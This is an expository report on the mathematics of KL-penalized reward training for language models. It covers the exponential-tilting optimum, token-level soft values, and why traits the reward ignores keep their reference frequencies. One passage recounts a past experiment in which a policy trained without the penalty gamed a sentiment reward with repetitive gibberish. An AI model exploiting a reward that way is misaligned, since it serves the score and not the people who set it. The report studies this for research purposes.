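# The closed-form optimum of KL-penalized reward training, and what it leaves unchanged from the reference model

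## Training a language model on reward with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The classic version of the method also penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model, a fixed copy made before this stage began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, measures this drift.

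For a reward combined with a KL penalty, there is an exact formula for the best possible result, given the starting model and the reward. A reward measures only a few of a text's many features, and the formula helps show how training affects the others.

### A language model as a distribution over whole outputs

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along an output y, written in answer to a prompt x, gives the probability of the whole output:

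$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_k \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all complete outputs. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, the model assigns some probability to "Paris.", some to "The capital of France is Paris.", and much less to an answer in Finnish. The theory below treats each complete output as a single item, regardless of how many tokens it contains.

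The model being trained, viewed as such a distribution, is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The *reference model* is the fixed model that the policy is penalized for moving away from. The two are normally identical at the start of reward training.

### From pretraining to reward

The reference model begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. The network learns to imitate this text indiscriminately. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code among the things such a model picks up. The model also picks up registers, languages and layout habits.

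Developers next apply instruction tuning, training the network on example requests paired with good responses so that it answers a question, where a raw pretrained model might continue with more questions. Reward training comes after that. If the reward is to come from human judgments, developers train a reward model between these two stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the stages after pretraining, presents them in this order.

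For such a reward, developers need a stand-in for the human judge, since nobody can read millions of outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four continuations of a passage at a time and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to assign a score r to each continuation, choosing its weights so that the probability

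$$\frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

came out high for the continuation y_b that the person had picked. About 5,000 such choices were enough for simple matters of style; for summaries the team collected 60,000. The judgments were noisy. Two of the paper's own authors, given the same four texts, agreed on the best one only about 60 percent of the time.

The other common kind of reward, a *verifiable reward*, comes from an automatic check and needs no human judge. For instance, a program might compare the final number in a solution with the known answer. The reward is typically 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other. Exact ties, which matter later in this report, are therefore very common with an automatic check, since all correct outputs earn the same 1, but rare with a reward model, which gives almost every output its own score.

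### Measuring the distance from the reference model

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, for a given prompt, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is an average over outputs sampled from the policy. For each output, we divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and the logarithm of that ratio is the quantity we average. The unit is the *nat* if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

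Suppose a model can answer a greeting only with "Hello" or "Hi", and the reference model uses each half the time. If training shifts the policy to 90 percent "Hello", its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats. A policy that always answers "Hello" would have a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats.

The divergence stays fairly small when a policy gives up outputs that the reference model produces, but becomes large when the policy takes up outputs that the reference model hardly ever produces. Dropping "Hi" altogether gives a divergence of only 0.69 nats, although "Hi" made up half of what the reference model produced. If the reference model had used "Hello" once in a hundred greetings, a policy that always says "Hello" would have a divergence of log 100, about 4.6 nats. If the reference model had never used "Hello", the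 divergence would be infinite. This asymmetry comes from averaging over the policy's samples. Averaging over the reference model's samples gives a different number (0.51 nats for the 90 percent policy). The literature often calls the version used here the reverse KL.

The log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so it grows quickly with length. Ziegler and colleagues let their policy for cheerful prose reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model over continuations of only 24 tokens. This is an average log-ratio of 10, which means that a typical continuation from the policy was about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the original model.

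### The penalized objective

Training aims at the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The inner expectation averages the reward over the policy's outputs for one prompt, and the outer expectation averages over the training prompts. The coefficient β, the *penalty strength*, is the amount subtracted from the objective for each nat of divergence from the reference model, so an additional nat improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than β. A smaller β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty.

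The greeting shows the trade. Give "Hello" a reward of 1 and "Hi" a reward of 0, and compare four policies:

| Share of "Hello" | Average reward | KL (nats) | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.5 | J at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.08 | **0.62** | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | **0.72** | 0.86 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.65 | **0.93** |

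As β falls, the best of the four policies changes from one with a mild preference for "Hello" to one that always outputs "Hello". The true optimum lies between the rows, and the next section derives it. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1, and they set β to 0.1 and 0.03 for their two summarization tasks.

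The same objective works for both kinds of reward, but it is no longer universal. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that many recent recipes for reasoning models set β to zero, which removes the penalty.

### Where the penalty came from

This line of work first used the penalty in music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its tunes wandered, and 63 percent of its notes were in stretches that repeated one note excessively. The team then turned some rules from a composition textbook (stay in key, begin on the tonic, resolve large leaps) into a reward.

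The team considered the rules an incomplete measure of success, because a tune can obey all of them and still be nothing like a song. So they kept a frozen copy of the original network and maximized the reward, divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from that copy. Apart from an overall factor, this is the objective above, with c as β. The mathematics came from KL control, a branch of control theory, and the paper's subtitle calls the approach "conservative fine-tuning".

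The repeated notes nearly disappeared. To check what the network had lost in training, Jaques and colleagues measured how probable each new melody was under the frozen copy. When a network was trained on the rules alone, the copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what random choice among the 38 possible actions would produce. By this measure, the network had lost what it had learned about songs. All three versions of the penalized method stayed above that level, and listeners rated their melodies higher than those of the original network. The listening test did not include the rules-only network, so the evidence against it comes from the probabilities.

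Three years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave three reasons for it. First, it keeps the policy's outputs varied. Second, it keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since its scores may be meaningless on other text. Third, it helps keep the text coherent and on topic in the style tasks, where people judged only how cheerful or vivid a continuation was. The team deliberately left coherence and relevance out of the reward and expected the reference model to supply them.

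They also ran the training without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment score as the reward. For three different story openings, the policy produced the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the sentiment classifier rated 99.97 percent positive. A second run replaced the penalty with a bonus for randomness and also produced gibberish, though it was more varied. Adding variety was evidently not enough. A bonus for randomness treats all strings alike, whereas the reference model holds detailed information about which strings are English.

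During the same project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so overnight the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept its English fluent but did not stop the content from changing, because the reward controlled the content.

### What reward maximization alone leaves open

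Without the penalty, the objective for a prompt is the average reward of the policy's outputs, weighted by their probabilities. This average is highest only when the policy assigns all its probability to outputs with the highest reward. If a single output has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces it every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this *distribution collapse* in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

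Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse requires neither a bad reward nor too little exploration. Even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the search covers every possible text, the optimum is still a model that produces the same text every time. They concede that there is a case for this in translation or summarization, where the user may want only the single best text. But they point out that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that methods that use the whole distribution often beat the single most likely output.

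With a verifiable reward, however, many outputs share the top score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example with five outputs, which have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 under the reference model. The first three are correct. A policy earns an average reward of 1 if it always produces the first output, if it produces each correct output a third of the time, or if it gives the correct outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps the reference model's proportions. Infinitely many policies earn this reward, and the objective favours none of them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves the same for any set of correct outputs and concludes that which of these policies a run ends up with depends only on the course of training.

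Some evidence suggests that training favours whichever correct output is already likelier. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealized learner and find that the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities p₁ and p₂ changes at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. If two correct outputs earn the same reward, a is the same for both, so the likelier one increases its lead. They call the resulting collapse inevitable. But their equation also implies that the effect weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches 1 and a approaches zero. How lopsided a real run becomes will therefore depend on its length. In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues with three correct outputs, most of the probability ended up on the one that was likeliest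 at the start.

### Traits that make no difference to the reward

Suppose a homework helper earns a reward of 1 if the final number in its solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before reward training, 30 percent of its correct solutions open with a friendly remark such as "Nice problem!" and the rest go straight to the algebra. The remark is a *reward-neutral trait*, a feature of outputs that makes no difference to the reward once the rewarded features are fixed. It would still be neutral if solutions with the remark were wrong more often, because correct solutions earn the same reward with or without it.

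On reward alone, a model that is always right is optimal whether it is always friendly or never friendly. The penalty breaks this tie, because changing the share of friendly openings among correct solutions from the reference model's share increases the divergence without increasing the reward. The same argument applies to any other trait that doesn't affect the reward, which could include the language the model reasons in, how often it uses bullet points, or the opinions it expresses on the way to an answer.

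## Deriving the optimal policy

A few lines of algebra prove that the penalized objective has exactly one best policy for each prompt. That policy's probability for each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

### Rewriting the objective

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. A policy π is then a list of probabilities, one for each possible output, and the objective is

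$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Start by moving the reward inside the logarithm. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β, except that the terms in the denominator do not sum to one. Their sum is the *normalizing constant* Z, and dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution, the *tilted distribution* π*:

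$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Now replace the denominator inside the logarithm with Z π*(y). The logarithm of Z separates from the rest, and because the policy's probabilities sum to one, it contributes exactly β log Z:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This is Gibbs' inequality, which follows from log t ≤ t − 1. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique maximizer, and its score is β log Z. Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove the result this way in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*.

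The last equation implies that any policy falls short of the best possible score by β times its KL divergence from the tilted distribution. The penalty uses a different divergence, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

A second derivation shows where the exponential comes from. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximizing something under a constraint, which here is that the probabilities sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective. This requires the quantity

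$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

to be the same for every output. If one output earns more reward than another, its log-ratio must be higher by the difference in reward divided by β. A log-ratio that rises linearly with reward means a probability that rises exponentially. The common value turns out to be β log Z. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same equation.

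### What the proof assumes

Dividing by Z requires Z to be finite. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, ensures this by assuming a finite vocabulary, outputs of bounded length and a bounded reward. Real training runs cap the length of outputs, so the condition is easy to meet, but without a cap Z can be infinite. Suppose a model could write exactly one output of each length n, with reference probability 1/2ⁿ and reward n. For β below about 1.44, Z would be infinite and there would be no best policy, because a longer output would always add more reward than KL penalty.

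Outputs with zero reference probability stay at zero, because zero times any finite factor is zero. A policy that produced such an output would have an infinite divergence and a score of minus infinity. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, draw the same conclusion about a training method whose target is a tilted version of a frozen model. The target can preserve or reweight that model's existing clusters of outputs but cannot add new ones.

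Language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero, because the usual final layer gives every token at least some probability. But very small probabilities have a similar effect. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy can multiply an output's probability by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An output that the reference model produces once in a trillion samples would still appear less than once in forty million.

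In the final step of the proof, the policy can be any distribution. A network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent every distribution, and Korbak and colleagues note that the tilted distribution may be one of those it cannot represent. The equation for J still holds for the policies that the network can represent. The best of these has the smallest KL divergence from the tilted distribution, but its probabilities may not match the formula exactly.

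The full objective averages over many prompts, and the proof treats each one separately. This is valid if the policy can change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to another. Each prompt x then has its own normalizing constant Z(x) and its own tilted distribution. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so an update for one prompt can change the answers to others. Prompts that never occur in training do not enter the objective, so the formula does not determine how the policy answers them.

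### A worked example

Suppose the reference model solves a math problem 40 percent of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. The factor exp(r/β) is then e² ≈ 7.39 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones, so correct answers have a total weight of 0.4 × 7.39 ≈ 2.96 and wrong answers have a total weight of 0.6. Z is the sum of these weights, about 3.56. Under the tilted distribution, a correct answer has probability 2.96/3.56, or about 83 percent.

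The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds of a correct answer start at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the tilt multiplies them by 7.39 to give about 4.9.

A policy that always answered correctly would have a higher average reward than the tilted distribution but a lower score on the objective. Even if it kept the reference model's proportions among correct answers, its divergence would be log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats, and its score would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.92 ≈ 0.54. The tilted distribution scores 0.5 × log 3.56 ≈ 0.63. At this β, the last 17 percentage points of accuracy would increase the divergence penalty by more than they would increase the average reward.

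Other values of β give different optima for the same problem:

| β | Correct answers | KL from the reference model (nats) | Best score, β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.005 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 100% | approaching 0.92 | approaching 1 |

The same method gives the exact optimum for the earlier greeting example, where only "Hello" earns a reward. The optimal probability of "Hello" is 73 percent at β = 1, 88 percent at β = 0.5 and 99.995 percent at β = 0.1.

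With a reward of 1 or 0, a given β multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt, but how much the success rate changes depends on the reference model's success rate. At β = 0.5, a rate of 90 percent rises to about 98.5 percent, while a rate of 0.1 percent rises to only about 0.7 percent. Raising the 0.1 percent rate to 83 percent would take a β of about 0.12.

### Very large and very small penalties

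As β grows, r/β shrinks towards zero for every output, so the factor exp(r/β) approaches 1. The tilted distribution approaches the reference model, and the best score approaches the reference model's own average reward.

As β goes to zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward. An output whose reward is lower by d gets exp(−d/β) times the factor of the best output, and this ratio goes to zero with β. Outputs that tie for the highest reward all get the same factor, so they keep the proportions they had under the reference model. Tomihari and Sato prove this for the case in which the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, and the argument works for any reward on a finite set of outputs.

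The penalty therefore determines which policy is optimal when several earn the same reward. In Dymetman's toy example with three correct outputs, as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the policy that is always correct and keeps the reference model's proportions among those outputs. This policy has the smallest divergence from the reference model of any always-correct policy, about 0.69 nats. Always producing the first output, which has a reference probability of 0.10, earns the same reward but has a divergence of about 2.3 nats.

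When β is exactly 0, this selection disappears and all the always-correct policies are tied again. So a tiny penalty and no penalty have different optima, though a short training run with a tiny penalty may stop long before the weak pull towards the reference proportions has any effect.

With a learned reward model, which rarely produces exact ties, the limit is usually a single output, as in distribution collapse.

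### The reference model as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which an updated belief is proportional to the prior belief times the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward. The tilted distribution is then the posterior, which is the reference model updated to account for the reward.

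Adding a constant to every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, because the extra factor cancels when we divide by Z. We can therefore shift the rewards so that the highest is zero. Every factor exp(r/β) then lies between 0 and 1, so we can treat it as the probability that a judge accepts an output sampled from the reference model. The accepted outputs follow exactly the tilted distribution.

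In the math problem, the judge accepts every correct answer and accepts a wrong one with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.135. Out of 1,000 answers from the reference model, it accepts all 400 correct ones and about 81 of the 600 wrong ones, so 83 percent of the accepted answers are correct. In principle, one could obtain the optimal policy without training by filtering the reference model's outputs this way. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering and reward training as two ways to approximate the same posterior. They also consider a strict filter that rejects any text with a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged, as in the limit of small β.

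Korbak and colleagues argue that this view separates two kinds of failure. A developer can choose the wrong target, because the reward does not capture what people want, or choose a good target but train a policy that approximates it badly. They also claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this training, and that matching a target distribution explains why the method works. Both descriptions have the same optimum, so the algebra cannot be used to decide between them.

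The likelihood is also a weak point in the Bayesian reading. In ordinary statistics, a model of how the data arose determines how strongly the evidence counts, but here the developer sets that strength by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such choices. It also doesn't explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) observed the average reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

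### Older versions of the formula

The mathematics is much older than language models. Statisticians call the operation exponential tilting and often credit it to Fredrik Esscher, whose name actuaries still attach to it. In physics, the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each state of a system at a fixed temperature, and that probability falls exponentially with the state's energy. Reward corresponds to negative energy and β to temperature. (Physicists use the letter β for the inverse of temperature, and some machine-learning papers follow them, so a large β can mean either a strong or a weak penalty.)

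Tilting by one reward and then by another gives the same distribution as tilting once by their sum. Suppose developers finish a run, make the result their new reference model, and train again with the same reward and β. If both runs reach their optimum, the result is the optimum of a single run from the original model with half the β. Replacing the reference model therefore weakens the penalty for moving away from the original.

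The closest earlier work is *control as inference*, a family of methods that treat choosing actions as probabilistic inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) brought several of these methods together. Levine gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal, sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward, and works out which actions are likely given that every step was optimal. His basic version starts from a uniform prior over actions, so the KL penalty reduces to a bonus for randomness. In language-model training, the reference model replaces the uniform prior.

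### The same optimum, one token at a time

So far we have treated each output as a single item, but a language model generates one token at a time. To sample from the tilted distribution, it must adjust each token's probability before the reward is available.

Suppose the 40 percent success rate on the math problem comes from two approaches. The reference model begins with "Factor" 80 percent of the time, and 30 percent of those solutions are correct. Otherwise it begins with "Substitute", and 80 percent of those solutions are correct. Each opening has its own normalizing constant, computed over the solutions that begin with it. At β = 0.5, the constant is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 ≈ 2.92 for "Factor" and 0.8 × 7.39 + 0.2 ≈ 6.11 for "Substitute". Multiplying the first token's reference probabilities by these constants and rescaling gives "Substitute" a probability of 34 percent, up from 20 percent.

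The *soft value* V of a partial text is β times the logarithm of this constant. For a finished output, V is the reward. For an unfinished text s, it follows from the values one token later:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{V(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(V(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$$

Here a is the next token and (s, a) is the text with that token added. The sum acts as a soft maximum. For large β it approaches the average of the later values under the reference model, and for small β it approaches the highest of them.

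Multiplying the token probabilities along an output recovers the formula for whole outputs. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only the final reward and V at the prompt, which equals β log Z. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this relation to move from whole responses to single tokens. The relation depends on the fact that, in text generation, the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token.

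Under the reference model, the average reward is 0.3 after "Factor" and 0.8 after "Substitute". Tilting the first token by these ordinary averages would raise "Substitute" to 40 percent, above its optimal probability. The optimal policy also improves the later tokens, so its solutions that begin with "Factor" are correct 76 percent of the time, and the reference model's 30 percent understates the value of that opening. More generally, Zhang points out that adjusting each token by its ordinary advantage (how much its average reward exceeds the average at that point) usually misses the whole-output optimum, whereas soft values recover it.

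Tomihari and Sato give another example of the need to look ahead. If the reward is the reference model's own log-probability for the output, the optimum raises each output's reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. Sharpening each token's probabilities by the same power generally gives a different result. Suppose one opening has probability 0.4 and a single possible continuation, while another has probability 0.6 divided equally among six continuations. At β = 1, the correct weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for the first opening and 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 for the second, so the first gets 73 percent of the probability. Sharpening token by token instead gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the first gets only 31 percent.

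Soft values can be computed exactly for small models. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) does this for a reference model in which each symbol depends only on the one before, working backwards from the end of the sequence with one matrix multiplication per step. A real language model has too many possible outputs to sum over. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ outputs of length 100, so training has to approximate the tilted distribution from samples.

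### When the environment is random

A model working as an agent does not write all of the text it conditions on. It may issue a web search, read results that it did not choose, and then write again. The probability of a whole run, or trajectory τ, is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here s_t is everything up to step t and a_t is what the policy writes next. Multiplying each trajectory's probability under the reference model by exp(R/β), where R is its total reward, does not give the optimal policy, because the resulting distribution also changes the environment's probabilities, and no policy can do that. The algebra still works, because the environment's probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference model and cancel in the log-ratio.

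Suppose an agent can use a reliable tool that always earns a reward of 0.5, or an unreliable one that earns 1 with probability 10 percent and 0 otherwise. The reference model picks each half the time, and β is 0.1. Tilting whole trajectories puts 94 percent of the probability on the unreliable tool, because that tool succeeds 99.96 percent of the time in the tilted distribution. The tool's actual success rate is still 10 percent, so an agent that copied these choices would earn an average reward of about 0.13, well below the reference model's 0.3.

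Levine describes this behavior as risk-seeking. The calculation treats the agent as if it could influence its own luck, at a price. His remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and optimize only the policy. The value of an action is then the ordinary average of the soft values that may follow it, and the soft maximum applies only to the policy's own choices:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

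For simplicity, the whole reward arrives at the end. Tilting whole trajectories in effect values the unreliable tool at 0.77, but its correct value is 0.1. With the correction, the optimal policy chooses that tool 1.8 percent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.49. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) derives the same kind of objective but replaces Levine's uniform prior with a reference policy, and the penalty becomes a sum of KL divergences, one for each decision.

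The exponential formula therefore still holds for each decision, with Q in place of the reward. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model equals Q − V, which is how good an action is relative to the soft value of the situation. They used the log-ratios of publicly released models to score agents' steps, and these scores beat measures based on the model's confidence. This suggests that trained models retain some of the formula's structure, but the support is loose because the researchers chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, and a score can be useful even if the policy isn't exactly optimal.

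Two trajectories with the same total reward can now change in probability by different factors if one of them depended on luck. For example, a success with the unreliable tool earns the highest reward available, but it is about 28 times rarer under the optimal policy than under the reference model. At any single decision, actions with the same Q still keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model.

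## Why traits the reward ignores keep their reference frequencies

For a single prompt, divide the description of each output into two parts. Part a contains every feature that affects the reward, such as whether the final answer is right. Part b contains everything else, such as tone, layout and language. The reward is then a function r(a), and the optimal policy has the same distribution of b given a as the reference model:

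$$\pi^*(b \mid a) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid a)$$

If 30 percent of the reference model's correct solutions open with a friendly remark, then 30 percent of the optimal policy's correct solutions do too, whatever the value of β. Since b covers all the remaining features at once, the relationships among them also stay the same. For example, if the reference model's friendly correct solutions are longer on average than its other correct solutions, the optimal policy's are longer by the same amount.

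### Two proofs

The quickest proof starts from the tilted distribution. Write the reference probability of an output as the probability of a times the probability of b given a:

$$\pi^*(a,b) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid a)$$

For a fixed a, the probabilities π_ref(b | a) sum to one, so summing π*(a,b) over b leaves the fraction, which is therefore π*(a). Dividing π*(a,b) by π*(a) cancels the exponential and gives π*(b | a) = π_ref(b | a).

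A second proof shows why a policy that changes b cannot be optimal. The log-ratio of an output is the log-ratio of a plus the log-ratio of b given a. Averaging over the policy's outputs gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\big) + \sum_a \pi(a)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(b \mid a) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid a)\big)$$

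If a policy's distribution of b given a differs from the reference model's, replacing it with the reference model's improves the penalized objective. The average reward stays the same, because it depends only on how often each a occurs. The first term of the divergence also stays the same, and the second falls to zero. The argument doesn't depend on the exponential formula, and it would still work if the developer replaced the average reward with another function of how often each a occurs.

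*Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the divergence in a similar way for a simplified model with several good and several bad answers. One term compares the total shares of good and bad answers. The paper also analyses using this term alone as the penalty, which affects the total share of bad answers but not the proportions within either group. The rest of the KL divergence penalizes changes to those proportions.

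At the optimum, the second term is zero, so all of the divergence comes from the rewarded features. In the earlier math problem, raising accuracy from 40 to 83 percent gave a divergence of 0.39 nats. This equals the divergence between two coins that land heads with those probabilities, even if each solution runs to thousands of tokens.

### Ratios, conditional frequencies and overall frequencies

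*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* remarks that training with a KL penalty "preserves the base policy while exponentially tilting it by the reward". "Preserves" could refer to any of three claims, each of which holds under different conditions.

The claim about *ratios* concerns two particular outputs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the ratio of their optimal probabilities as

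$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays at its reference value for every β. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another both before and after training. They point out that lowering β therefore does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. This matters for the loss of diversity discussed in the next section.

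The claim about conditional frequencies is the theorem above, which requires all outputs with the same a to earn the same reward and applies to one prompt at a time. If we pool the correct answers to several prompts, the share with a neutral trait can change. Suppose a model answers an easy prompt correctly 90 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time. It writes formally in 10 percent of its answers to the easy prompt and 50 percent of its answers to the hard one, whether or not they are correct. With equal numbers of each prompt, 14 percent of the reference model's correct answers are formal. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy answers the prompts correctly 98.5 and 45 percent of the time, and about 23 percent of its correct answers are formal. The share rises because more of the correct answers now come from the hard prompt, which the model answers formally more often, even though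 its rate of formal answers to each prompt is unchanged.

The *overall*, or marginal, frequency of a trait is an average of its conditional frequencies, and training changes the weights:

$$\pi^*(b) = \sum_a \pi^*(a)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid a)$$

If a trait is independent of the reward under the reference model, it is equally common at every reward level, so reweighting answers by reward doesn't change its overall frequency. A trait that is more common among correct answers usually becomes more common overall as accuracy rises, even if the reward ignores it.

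Training multiplies a trait's frequency by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference outputs that have the trait, divided by Z. With a reward of 1 or 0, this factor equals 1 only if outputs with the trait are correct exactly as often as outputs in general. With more than two reward levels, the factor can equal 1 by chance at one value of β, but it equals 1 at every β only if the reward is independent of the trait in the reference model.

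### An independent trait

Take the earlier math problem again, with 40 percent accuracy and β = 0.5, and suppose the reference model also writes formally 30 percent of the time, whether or not its answer is correct. The tilt multiplies the weight of both kinds of correct answer by 7.39, and dividing by Z ≈ 3.56 gives the optimal policy:

| Type of answer | Reference model | Weight after the tilt | Optimal policy |
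|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formal | 12% | 0.887 | 24.9% |
| Correct, informal | 28% | 2.069 | 58.2% |
| Wrong, formal | 18% | 0.180 | 5.1% |
| Wrong, informal | 42% | 0.420 | 11.8% |

Accuracy is 83 percent, as before. Formal answers still make up 24.9 + 5.1 = 30 percent of the total, and 30 percent of both the correct and the wrong answers.

The chain rule lets us calculate how much any other level of formality would lower the policy's score on the objective. The optimal policy scores 0.63. An equally accurate policy that was formal half the time would have an extra 0.087 nats of divergence and score 0.59. One that was always formal would have an extra log(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 nats and score 0.03, below the untrained reference model's 0.40.

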